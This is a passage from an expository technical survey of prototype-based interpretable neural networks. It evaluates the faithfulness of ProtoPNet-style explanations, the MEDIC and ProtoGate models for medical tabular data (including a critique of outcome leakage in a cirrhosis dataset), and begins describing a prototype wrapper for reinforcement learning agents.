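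Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels in its heatmap. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the highlighted region, these changes would not affect it.

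They recorded how far the score fell and how far the box moved. To measure the movement, they divided the area shared by the old and new boxes by the total area the two cover, then subtracted the result from 1. For example, if a box 50 pixels wide and 50 high moves 10 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 3,000, so the change is about 33%.

The comparison also includes TesNet, which scores patches with dot products instead of distances, and ProtoTree, which replaces the readout with a decision tree. All but one of the networks in the table use a ResNet-34 encoder.

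| Network | Change in box | Fall in score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

Changes to the image outside the box lowered ProtoPNet's best score by almost a quarter on average, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes of other species then scored above it. The effect was smaller with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to the smaller image area that feeds into each of its vectors.

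The heatmaps are therefore unreliable but not arbitrary, since on average three quarters of the score remained even though the attack searched for the most damaging changes. The falls in score are hard to compare across networks, because ProtoPNet's logarithm makes the scores of close matches very sensitive to small changes in distance. By the formula in the previous section, the woodpecker head's score of 6.5 would fall by 24% if its squared distance rose from 0.0015 to about 0.007, which is still a close match. TesNet uses dot products without a logarithm, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this similarity function explains most of its stability.

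They also proposed a two-part fix. The simpler part covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the encoder can't rely on distant clues always being present. The other part runs each training image through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and adds an alignment loss that penalises any change in the heatmap. This lengthens training by about 40%.

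| ProtoPNet training | Change in box | Fall in score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random rectangles | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random rectangles and strong alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The rectangles alone removed most of the fall in score and raised accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. Adding the alignment loss improved the heatmaps further but eliminated the gain in accuracy. On Stanford Cars the rectangles alone made no difference, and the alignment loss was necessary. With both, the fall in score shrank from 28.4% to 1.3% and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 88%.

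PixPNet, by Carmichael and colleagues, instead changes the architecture to limit the area of the image that each latent vector can depend on. It also calculates exactly which pixels belong to that area, so pixels outside the displayed region cannot affect the score. Carmichael and colleagues report that this did not reduce accuracy. Stopping VGG-16 after its third block would have a similar effect, since each vector there depends on a square 44 pixels wide. However, a prototype can no longer represent a larger pattern, such as the overall shape of a bird.

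A small area guarantees where the evidence came from, but not which feature in that area the encoder used. If the area contains an eye and some leaves, the encoder may be responding to the leaves.

Researchers can also change the heatmap method without changing the network. Prototypical relevance propagation traces a similarity score back through the encoder's layers and divides it among the pixels. Schlinge and colleagues tested these maps by adding noise outside the highlighted region and found them most reliable for PIPNet, less reliable for ProtoPNet, and least reliable for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. Different methods can produce different heatmaps from the same trained network. The similarity score is part of the network's own calculation, but the heatmap is a post-hoc explanation of where the score came from, and it can be wrong.

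### Does a prototype keep to one body part?

The training losses don't require a prototype to stand for the same part in every photograph. A prototype that matches the wing in one photograph and the belly in the next can satisfy ProtoPNet's cluster cost just as well as one that always matches the wing.

Huang and colleagues measure this with CUB's labels, which mark the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. They find where a prototype's score is highest, centre a 72 by 72 pixel box there, and list the parts inside the box. They repeat this for every test image of the prototype's species. The prototype counts as consistent if any single part appears in the box in at least 80% of the images. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass.

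The stability score measures how often a prototype's box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the image. Suppose the box contains the beak in four of five photographs. That is 80%, so the prototype is consistent. If noise changes the list of parts in two of the five photographs, its stability is 60%. The stability test is strict because a slight movement of the box can change which parts it contains.

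The table gives the results with a ResNet-34 encoder. Deformable ProtoPNet uses prototypes made of several pieces that can move relative to each other.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |

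Across five encoders, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. The albatross heads and warbler wings that Chen and colleagues displayed were real examples, but most prototypes don't match the same body part so reliably. Huang and colleagues show a consistent and an inconsistent prototype from the yellow-billed cuckoo. The first matched the head in 97% of the test images, while the second matched the wing, belly or feet in different images.

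More accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes, and ProtoPNet's consistency rose during training along with its accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. But the correlation doesn't show that consistent prototypes cause higher accuracy, because better features could improve both.

Their own network improved on all three measures. They first revised ProtoPNet by replacing distances with dot products, adding a loss that makes a species' prototypes differ from each other, and changing some training settings. They then made two larger changes.

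Huang and colleagues found that refitting ProtoPNet's readout sometimes gives a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a better match lowers that species' score. One remedy was a new readout that computes each class score as a weighted average of the scores of that class's own prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1.

The other change is a loss that preserves spatial information. Early layers of an encoder retain the location of features because each vector depends on a small area of the image, but deeper layers can lose this information. The loss measures the similarity between every pair of positions in an early layer and in the last layer, and penalises large differences between the two measurements.

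| Version, with ResNet-34 | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| With the new readout | 67.5% | 69.9% | 83.6% |
| With the new readout and spatial loss | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from the revisions, before either of the larger changes was made. Huang and colleagues attribute the readout's contribution to removing the weights between prototypes and other classes, which had forced similar parts of different species apart. That may not be the whole reason, because ProtoPNet's initial weights of 1 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0, as the previous section showed. The new readout also averages a class's scores instead of adding them, which makes the gaps between logits much smaller, and this could matter as much.

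A consistency score depends on where the boxes are, and Huang and colleagues place them using the same enlarged heatmaps that Sacha and colleagues found unreliable. Each box also covers about a tenth of the image. On a bird's head, it can contain the beak, eye, forehead and throat, so a head prototype can count as consistent without clearly responding to one of them more than the others. The score is therefore better at detecting prototypes that match different parts in different images than at showing what the other prototypes represent.

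Schlinge and colleagues repeated the measurement on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet with a different formula, which averages the coverage of body parts and has no 80% threshold. They also located the parts with relevance propagation instead of enlarged heatmaps. Consistency was low for all three networks, and PIPNet scored only slightly higher than the others. PIPNet's designers had reported purer prototypes, but they had checked only the ten training images closest to each prototype. A prototype can match the same part in those ten images and different parts in the rest.

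The 2025 comparison also weakens the case for ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to remove prototypes of the background. On CUB, pruning removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. The same rule had removed 666 prototypes for Wang and colleagues, so its effect depends heavily on how the network was trained.

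### Do the displayed matches determine the class?

An explanation usually shows only a few of the prototypes. In the penguin example from the first section, the network classified one bird as a royal penguin and another as an emperor, although the strongest match for both was a royal penguin's beak. Soria and colleagues use abductive latent explanations to find how many matches a reader would need to see. Such an explanation is a set of facts about the latent representation that guarantees the predicted class, regardless of the rest.

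The simplest kind of explanation adds prototypes from the highest score down, so no hidden prototype can score higher than the lowest one shown. The method then gives the hidden prototypes the scores between zero and that limit that would most hurt the predicted class. If that class still scores highest, the explanation is complete.

The first penguin has a royal beak score of 8. If a reader sees only this score, the emperor beak, emperor neck patch and black back could all score 8 too, and the royal crest could score 0. With the weights given earlier, the emperor total would be 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal total 40 + 80 = 120. If the reader also sees the next-highest score, 3 for the neck patch, the hidden scores can be at most 3. The emperor total is then at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, below the corresponding royal total of 15 + 80 = 95.

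| Penguin | Prototypes shown | Total for the predicted class in the worst case | Total for the other class | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, classed as royal | Royal beak | 120 | 216 | No |
| First, classed as royal | Royal beak, emperor neck patch | 95 | 81 | Yes |
| Second, classed as emperor | Royal beak, emperor neck patch, emperor beak | 130 | 170 | No |
| Second, classed as emperor | The same three and royal crest | 130 | 110 | Yes |

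Two of the five prototypes are enough for the first bird, which the network classified by a wide margin. The second bird, which it classified by a narrower margin, needs four.

Another kind of abductive explanation uses the geometry of the latent space. In the earlier example, the prototypes are (1, 1) for class A and (4, 2) for class B. They are √10, or about 3.16, apart. The activations (1, 2) are at a distance of 1 from A's prototype, so by the triangle inequality they must be at least 3.16 − 1 = 2.16 from B's. The distance to A's prototype is therefore enough to show that A's is nearer. With a grid of patches, each fact in the explanation is the distance between one patch and one prototype.

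Soria and colleagues computed explanations for ProtoPNets on several datasets. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed when the method adds them in order of score.

| Dataset | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 217.0 | 352.0 |

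ProtoPNet explanations traditionally show about ten prototypes, but on average this was enough only for the handwritten digits. Using distances helped on CIFAR-10, where the grid has a single position and an average of 6.6 distances was enough for a correct prediction. On CUB, correct predictions needed an average of 671 distances, and wrong ones needed all 98,000.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, but "incomplete" would be fairer. Their guarantee has to hold for every combination of hidden scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. The ten strongest matches may therefore indicate the right class for most real images without proving it. Still, the result shows that a person can't check a prediction from the displayed matches alone. They would have to read hundreds of scores, which is too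 many to be a useful explanation.

Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones on every dataset where the model made errors. Explanation length could therefore serve as a warning sign, although a small gap between the two highest class scores might give much the same warning with less computation.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that don't use ordinary distances. The table shows the results on CUB for explanations that add prototypes in order of score. The Gaussian network gives each prototype a width as well as a position, so some prototypes can be matched more loosely than others.

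| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIPNet | 82.7% | 18 |

PIPNet's explanations are short because of its design. The shares at each position add up to 1, so a prototype with a share of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for all the others. Most of the readout weights are zero, so few prototypes can affect a given class. However, the number of prototypes in an explanation varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38, and on Oxford Flowers even the shortest kind of PIPNet explanation needed 103 prototypes on average.

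These guarantees cover only the steps from the latent representation to the prediction. They establish that the listed scores lead to the predicted class, but a listed prototype may still match different body parts in different images or have a misleading heatmap.

### Do the explanations help people?

The best-known human study of these explanations is *HIVE*, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022). Nearly 1,000 people judged four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

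In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For the prototype networks, they also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region. In another task, they saw explanations for several classes and had to pick the correct class. Participants are less likely to succeed at the second task by simply trusting the explanations, because every option has one.

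The explanations made people trust the predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. Participants also had trouble using the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Their similarity ratings often disagreed with the networks' scores, so the semantic gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had produced with altered images also appeared with unaltered ones.

Huang and colleagues based their scores on labelled body parts because they consider human studies laborious and subjective. Their scores take less work and are easier to reproduce, but they can't replace a human study. Even if a prototype always matches the head, a person may still be unable to tell from it that the network has confused two species with similar heads.

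*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested separately whether online participants could interpret the prototypes, found the matched regions similar, and could follow the network's decision. Soria and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can interpret prototype networks. That conclusion is compatible with the results of *HIVE*, since someone can recognise a wing in both pictures and still not know whether the network named the right bird.

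## A fully connected network for patient records

Matches to a prototype are easier to check in patient records than in bird photographs, where deciding whether two patches match takes labelled body parts or human judges. If a prototype stands for patients with high copper and high cholesterol, anyone can look up whether a new patient has either.

A patient record is a row in a table, with columns for age, treatment, blood tests and so on. ProtoPNet can cut a photograph into square patches because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. Table columns can be reordered without losing information, so a block of adjacent columns is not a natural part of a record. The columns also have different units. A difference of 100 is small for alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme whose values run into the thousands in some patients, but extremely large for prothrombin time, a clotting test that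 usually takes about 11 seconds.

*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) presents MEDIC (Model for Explainable Diagnosis using Interpretable Concepts), a network in which a part is a few columns with a range of values for each. One of its prototypes stands for patients with a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, and no spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin.

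### From measurements to bins

MEDIC first sorts every measurement into one of three ranges, or bins. Each bin k has a learned centre μ_k, and a measurement x belongs to the bin to the degree

b_k(x) = exp(−(x − μ_k)² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(x − μⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The number σ, also learned, sets how gradual the transition is between adjacent bins. The formula is the same softmax over negative squared distances as in the first section, with the bin centres as one-dimensional prototypes.

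The soft bins change smoothly with x, so gradient descent can move the centres. Later in training, MEDIC switches to hard bins, which assign each measurement entirely to the nearest centre. The boundaries then lie halfway between neighbouring centres. Bilirubin centres of 0.30, 1.28 and 5.58, for example, would produce the boundaries that MEDIC learned, 0.79 and 3.43. With σ = 0.5, the two versions look like this:

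| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Soft bins | Hard bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.59, 0.41, 0.00) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.8 | (0.49, 0.51, 0.00) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 5.0 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0, 0, 1) |

Hard bins are easier to read, but the smallest recorded difference in bilirubin can now move a patient into another category.

Karolczak and Stefanowski compare the learned boundaries with clinical reference values. For albumin, a blood protein, the lower boundary is 3.70, close to the clinical limit of 3.5. For triglycerides, it is 137, and the clinical limit is 150. They also count prothrombin time as a success because its boundaries, 10.52 and 10.93 seconds, fall within the normal range of 10 to 13. This is weaker evidence, because boundaries inside the normal range don't separate normal results from abnormal ones. For copper, the lowest bin ends at −8.98, a value no patient can have, so copper effectively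 has two bins.

### Masks, parts and prototypes

The bins give three columns of zeros and ones for each measurement. These columns, together with columns for categories such as treatment or sex, form the patient's binary vector. MEDIC multiplies this vector, column by column, by each of p learned masks, and each product is one part of the patient's data. A mask is a list of weights, most of them ideally zero.

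A single small fully connected network with ReLU activations turns every part into a vector of 2 to 16 numbers. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from each part's vector to each prototype and keeps the smallest distance for each prototype, as ProtoPNet keeps the best-matching patch.

Suppose a patient's record has two parts, which the network places at (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the prototypes are again (1, 1) and (4, 2). The squared distances from the two parts to the first prototype are 1 and 5, and those to the second are 9 and 1. The prototype layer therefore outputs 1 for each prototype, using the first part of the record for the first prototype and the second part for the second.

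The readout is a weighted sum of these distances, as in the digit network. However, each distance can come from a different part, so the sum doesn't generally reduce to the distance to one average prototype. Training doesn't assign prototypes to classes, so only the readout weights show which outcome each one supports.

### Training in three stages

The loss is the cross-entropy plus two terms. The first keeps the masks sparse:

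sparsity = λ_s · (1 / pd′) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|

Here Mᵢⱼ is the weight of mask i for column j, and d′ is the number of binary columns. This penalty pushes a weight of 0.05 towards zero just as hard as a weight of 0.9, so weak weights tend to disappear. The second term spreads out the n prototypes:

diversity = −λ_d · (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖, summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

For the prototypes (1, 1) and (4, 2), the average distance is √10, so the term is −3.16 λ_d. Moving the prototypes further apart lowers the loss.

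| Stage | Bins | Masks | Prototypes | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soft | Any weights | Free vectors | Everything |
| 2 | Hard and frozen | Rounded to 0 or 1 | Free vectors | The rest of the network |
| 3 | Hard and frozen | 0 or 1 | Projected onto real parts and frozen | The readout only |

After projection, each prototype is the encoding of part of a real patient's record, which MEDIC can print as a list of conditions. But unlike the digit network, which has R₁, MEDIC has no loss term that pulls prototypes towards real parts before projection, and its diversity term may push them away. Projection can therefore move a prototype a long way, and refitting the readout has to compensate for that change.

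Many of the prototypes are duplicates. The best configuration for cirrhosis had room for 52 prototypes but produced only 14 distinct ones. For kidney disease the figures were 40 and 10, and for diabetes 44 and 8. Karolczak and Stefanowski see this as a sign that the network regulates itself and uses only informative patterns. The diversity term may also be responsible, because duplicates can increase the average distance between prototypes. For example, four prototypes evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 3 are 1.67 apart on average, but if two sit at each end, the average is 2. Two of the 14 cirrhosis prototypes are also printed with the same conditions, so a reader sees only 13.

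Karolczak and Stefanowski advise lowering λ_s from a high starting value until the parts settle at a readable size, ideally fewer than five to seven features each. The cirrhosis prototypes have between three and nine conditions.

### Accuracy

The experiments score each method by its g-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly labels healthy). A sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 give a g-mean of √0.45, or about 0.67. A classifier that labels every patient healthy has a sensitivity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero, no matter how rare the disease is.

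Random forest and XGBoost, the strongest usual methods for tables, each combine many decision trees.

| Method | Cirrhosis | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.6564 | 0.9889 | 0.7327 |
| Random forest | 0.6742 | 1.0000 | 0.7432 |
| XGBoost | 0.6840 | 0.9889 | 0.7453 |
| Plain fully connected network | 0.6765 | 1.0000 | 0.7381 |
| MEDIC | 0.6889 | 1.0000 | 0.7367 |

MEDIC came first on cirrhosis, tied for first on kidney disease, and came fourth of five on diabetes. The differences are tiny and the datasets are small, with 312, 158 and 768 patients respectively. Only 19 of the cirrhosis patients received a liver transplant, one of the three outcomes to predict. Recognising one more of them would raise the sensitivity for that class by 5 percentage points, while MEDIC's lead over XGBoost is half a point. The kidney data can't show which method is better, because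 even a single decision tree is nearly perfect on them.

Each method had 100 tuning trials to maximise its g-mean in five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn after training on the rest. If the published scores come from the same folds, they are somewhat too high for every method. The bins, masks and prototypes appear to reduce accuracy little or not at all on these three datasets.

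### One patient and his five closest prototypes

Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the explanations with a cirrhosis patient whom MEDIC correctly assigned to the class "death". They list the five most similar prototypes with their conditions. The table below compares those conditions with the patient's values. SGOT is another liver enzyme.

| Similarity | Conditions met | Conditions the patient violates |
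|---|---|---|
| 0.864 | 4 of 7 | No enlarged liver; SGOT from 80 to 144; triglycerides of 172 or more |
| 0.846 | 1 of 4 | No enlarged liver; cholesterol of 667 or more; copper of 103.76 or more |
| 0.834 | 3 of 6 | No enlarged liver; SGOT from 80 to 144; follow-up of 2,343 days or more |
| 0.824 | 4 of 9 | No enlarged liver; SGOT from 80 to 144; follow-up of 2,343 days or more; albumin of 3.82 or more; prothrombin time under 10.52 |
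| 0.798 | 4 of 8 | No enlarged liver; SGOT from 80 to 144; triglycerides of 172 or more; prothrombin time under 10.52 |

(The first prototype's limit for alkaline phosphatase appears in print as 366. The learned boundary is 3,668, so this is probably a misprint, and the table counts the condition as met.)

The patient violates 18 of the 34 conditions. His liver is enlarged, and all five prototypes require a liver that isn't. The second-closest prototype describes patients with very high cholesterol and high copper. His cholesterol is 370 and his copper is 42, so he meets only one of its conditions, the absence of spider-shaped blood vessels. He meets two of the three conditions in the prototype quoted at the start of this section, but that prototype isn't among the five closest.

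The prototypes also contradict each other. The closest requires a follow-up of less than 2,152 days and the third-closest requires at least 2,343, yet their similarities differ by only 0.03. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless write that the absence of an enlarged liver contributed to this patient's classification.

None of this is necessarily a programming error. The conditions describe the training patient who supplied the prototype, but the network compares vectors of at most 16 numbers, and very different parts can have similar vectors. Suppose the small network adds 1 for high copper, 1 for high cholesterol and 2 for middling bilirubin. A part with high copper and high cholesterol and a part with only middling bilirubin both total 2, so the distance between them is zero even though they share no conditions.

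The best-match step makes this more likely. MEDIC compares a prototype with all of the patient's parts, including those from other masks, so the part that matched the copper and cholesterol prototype may contain neither column. ProtoPNet's explanations show the matching patch of the new photograph next to the prototype, but Karolczak and Stefanowski show only the prototype. A reader therefore can't tell which of the patient's values produced the similarity of 0.846. They also leave out the readout weights, so it isn't clear whether this match counted for or against the prediction of death.

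This is the semantic gap from the previous section, and here it can be checked by hand. People read a list of conditions as a rule that a patient either meets or doesn't, but a latent distance is a matter of degree. If every condition holds for the same mask, the patient's part equals the prototype's part and the distance is zero. At any greater distance, the conditions guarantee nothing about the patient. Marking which conditions he meets and printing his matching part beside the prototype's would make the explanation much less misleading, with almost no extra work.

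### A column that contains the outcome

Four of the five closest prototypes use the follow-up time, the column N_Days. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe it in one place as the time since registration and in another as the length of hospital stays. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cirrhosis Patient Survival Prediction* (2023), the dataset's documentation, defines N_Days as the number of days from registration to death, transplantation or the end of the study in July 1986, whichever came first. It lists the column's role as "Other", not "Feature".

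For patients who died, N_Days is therefore the number of days they lived after registering. The example patient died after 1,217 days. No doctor could have entered that number at registration, when a prediction would have been useful.

The column also gives away much of the answer. R-universe, a repository for the programming language R, hosts the records of the original trial, which the Mayo Clinic ran from 1974 to 1984. Splitting the first 200 patients at MEDIC's own boundary gives these counts:

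| Follow-up | Died | Transplant | Neither by the end of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,152 days | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| 2,152 days or more | 33 | 5 | 85 |

Of the 77 patients with under 2,152 days of follow-up, 72 died. The pattern must be weaker for patients who registered late, because someone who registered in 1984 and survived had at most about two and a half years of follow-up by July 1986. Still, a network given the follow-up column is partly being given the outcome. The other methods presumably had the same column, so the comparison may be fair, but the cirrhosis scores don't measure how well any of the methods would predict a new patient's survival.

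The trial records show two more problems with the example. One record matches the patient almost exactly but has no cholesterol or triglyceride value. The repository's documentation describes filling such gaps with averages, which is probably where his 370 and 125 came from. Two of the five prototypes require triglycerides under 137, so he meets those conditions only because of a value that is missing from the trial record. The record also puts him in treatment group 2, which is the placebo group according to McGill University's *Primary Biliary Cirrhosis*, a key to the trial's codes. Karolczak and Stefanowski read his "Drug = 1" as a sign that he took the drug, but it very probably means that he didn't.

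MEDIC's prototypes make the leak easier to find, because they show N_Days explicitly and a list of 14 short rules is much easier to audit than the weights of an ordinary network. But readers will recognize the leak only if they know what the N_Days column means, and MEDIC's designers missed the leak themselves.

### Comparing a patient with masked patients

*ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2023) took a different approach to tables with thousands of columns and very few rows. Its seven biomedical datasets contain 2,000 to 5,966 features for 62 to 197 patients or samples. With so many features, choosing which ones to use matters most.

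ProtoGate gives each patient an individual mask. A gating network reads the full record x and outputs a number μ for every feature, and the mask value is

s = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

where ε is random noise during training. Features with s = 0 drop out. One penalty removes features from the first layer of the gating network, which all patients share, so that ProtoGate favours features that matter for everyone. Another keeps each patient's own mask short, and it can bring back a feature that the shared layer dropped.

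The classifier then multiplies the record by its mask, finds the K most similar masked training patients, and predicts the most common class among them. The loss is K minus the expected number of those K neighbours that share the patient's class. The classifier has no learned weights, so training can reduce this loss only by improving the masks. Sorting has no useful gradient, so ProtoGate uses a smooth approximation of it during training and ordinary sorting afterwards.

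ProtoGate's prototypes are the masked training patients themselves, so they need no projection. ProtoGate also measures distances between the masked values without passing them through another network, which avoids MEDIC's problem of different parts having similar vectors.

To prevent what they call co-adaptation, Jiang and colleagues used a classifier without weights. When a feature selector and a classifier learn together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. Jiang and colleagues cite a method that recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from one pixel per image. The value of a single pixel carries almost no information about the digit, but the selector can identify the digit to the classifier by choosing a different pixel for each one.

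A classifier without weights makes this harder but doesn't seem to rule it out, because the gating network also masks the training patients' records. If the network selected gene 1 for every patient it classified as ill and gene 2 for everyone else, the masked records would fall into two groups regardless of what those genes do. Even two patients with identical values for a gene are far apart if only one of their masks includes it.

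Jiang and colleagues tested for the problem on three artificial datasets in which they knew the informative features. They ranked ten methods by accuracy and by how well they found the right features. LSPIN, which also selects features for each patient, ranked first for accuracy on one dataset but sixth for finding the right features. ProtoGate never ranked better for accuracy than for finding the right features. This is good evidence that ProtoGate does not have a severe form of the problem, though only on artificial data.

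The table compares ProtoGate with two simpler methods on the real datasets. Lasso is a linear model that uses few features. The figures are balanced accuracies, averaged over 25 runs.

| Dataset | ProtoGate | Plain fully connected network | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| colon | 83.95% | 80.00% | 79.40% |
| lung | 93.44% | 96.47% | 94.47% |
| meta-dr | 60.43% | 57.89% | 58.58% |
| meta-pam | 95.96% | 96.17% | 95.15% |
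| prostate | 90.58% | 87.22% | 91.18% |
| tcga-2y | 61.18% | 60.18% | 56.99% |
| toxicity | 92.34% | 94.48% | 91.86% |

ProtoGate had the best average rank of 17 methods, 2.00, followed by the plain network with 3.86. It beat the plain network on four datasets and lost on three. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points on the colon data, so ProtoGate's advantage is more that it ranked consistently well across datasets than that it clearly beat the other methods. Both kinds of feature selection helped. On the toxicity data, removing the penalty on the shared layer lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.4%, and removing the penalty on individual masks lowered it to 70.3%.

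No experiment compares ProtoGate with MEDIC on the same data. Another design, *ProtoNAM* (2024), adds prototypes to a model that computes a separate function of each column and sums the results.

### The case for prototypes in tables

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) makes a general case for prototypes in tabular data. The most common explanations for predictions from such data are importance scores, which give each column a number for its effect on the prediction. A reader may have to combine dozens of these numbers mentally. The paper cites experiments in which such scores made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes or more willing to accept them.

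A prototypical part combines several columns into one idea. Their example is a home of at least 250 square metres, built in 2020 or later and no more than 2 kilometres from the city centre, which most people would recognise as a luxury property. They argue that people naturally sort things by comparing them with typical examples, so a part like this takes less effort to judge. A part that makes no sense, such as an applicant's ID number combined with the time of day, should make the reader suspicious.

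They also argue that different kinds of explanation can reveal different things about a model. Importance scores identify the columns that matter. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but may suggest something impossible, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD. Prototypes show where real data lie, and a new case far from all of them can be a warning.

The argument about real data is sound, but a projected part guarantees only that one training patient had this combination, not that it is common. The usefulness of low similarity as a warning also depends on the encoder. MEDIC gave its example patient a similarity of 0.846 to a prototype with which he had almost nothing in common, so low similarity can hardly be a reliable warning there. The HIVE study of image classifiers is evidence against the idea that readers will be suspicious, since its participants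 tended to trust wrong predictions that came with prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves concede that the supposed mental benefits remain largely unproven in demanding real settings.

They also acknowledge that little work of this kind exists. They write that one cannot simply add a prototype layer to a standard network for tables, because the columns have no spatial order and mix numbers with categories, and because distances in a raw space with many dimensions become nearly equal. The network first has to learn a smaller space in which distances are meaningful. They call MEDIC domain-specific because it relies on reference ranges for laboratory tests, and count it among a few "preliminary attempts".

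Several of their open problems bear directly on the MEDIC example. Unlike CUB, which has labelled beaks and wings, no table dataset has known correct parts, so they propose artificial datasets with built-in parts. ProtoGate's tests did this for single features, but not for ranges or combinations. They also want distances that reflect how the network uses its inputs, and a way to decode every latent prototype into exact feature boundaries. Decoding alone would not have helped the cirrhosis patient, because his prototypes already had exact boundaries and the distance didn't take them into account.

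Neural networks still often perform worse than boosted trees on tabular data. Existing prototype methods handle flat lists of parts, but a table with thousands of columns may need small parts that combine into larger ones. Most methods only classify, and they assume that the data stay the same after training. Nobody has established how many prototypes a person can use at once with tabular data.

Privacy is a harder problem with patient records than with bird photos. A prototype that displays a complete medical record could identify the patient or reveal that they were in the training data. A prototype that displays only part of a record discloses less, but nine exact conditions may still single out one of 312 patients. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. These would not correspond to real cases that a doctor could look up, so they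 would need to be grounded in some other way.

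## A prototype layer around a frozen agent

MEDIC and the image networks trained their encoders for comparing inputs with prototypes. A prototype layer can also go on top of a trained network whose weights stay frozen. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) did this for reinforcement learning agents in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) chooses actions by comparing the current situation with a few examples that people picked in advance, such as a left turn.

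In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward or penalty for the result. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Choosing an action is much like classifying an image. In the game Pong, the agent sees the last four frames and has six possible actions, so it computes six scores and takes the action with the highest. In Car Racing, a simple driving game seen from above, the agent computes three scores, which directly set how strongly the car steers, accelerates and brakes.

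### From activations to an action

The original agent consists of an encoder and a final linear layer, which turns the activations z into scores. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer with a prototype layer and a new readout.

The prototypes start as real states. For Car Racing, the concepts are left turn, right turn, accelerate and brake, according to the code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*. The frozen encoder processes the current state and an example state for each concept. A small trainable transformation then maps both sets of activations into a new space, where PW-Net measures the squared distance d between them. Each pair of an action and a prototype has its own transformation. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) describes this transformation as a single linear layer, while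 the code's documentation describes it as a small network with several layers.

The similarity score is log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), practically the same as in ProtoPNet. The readout multiplies each score by a hand-set weight and sums the results.

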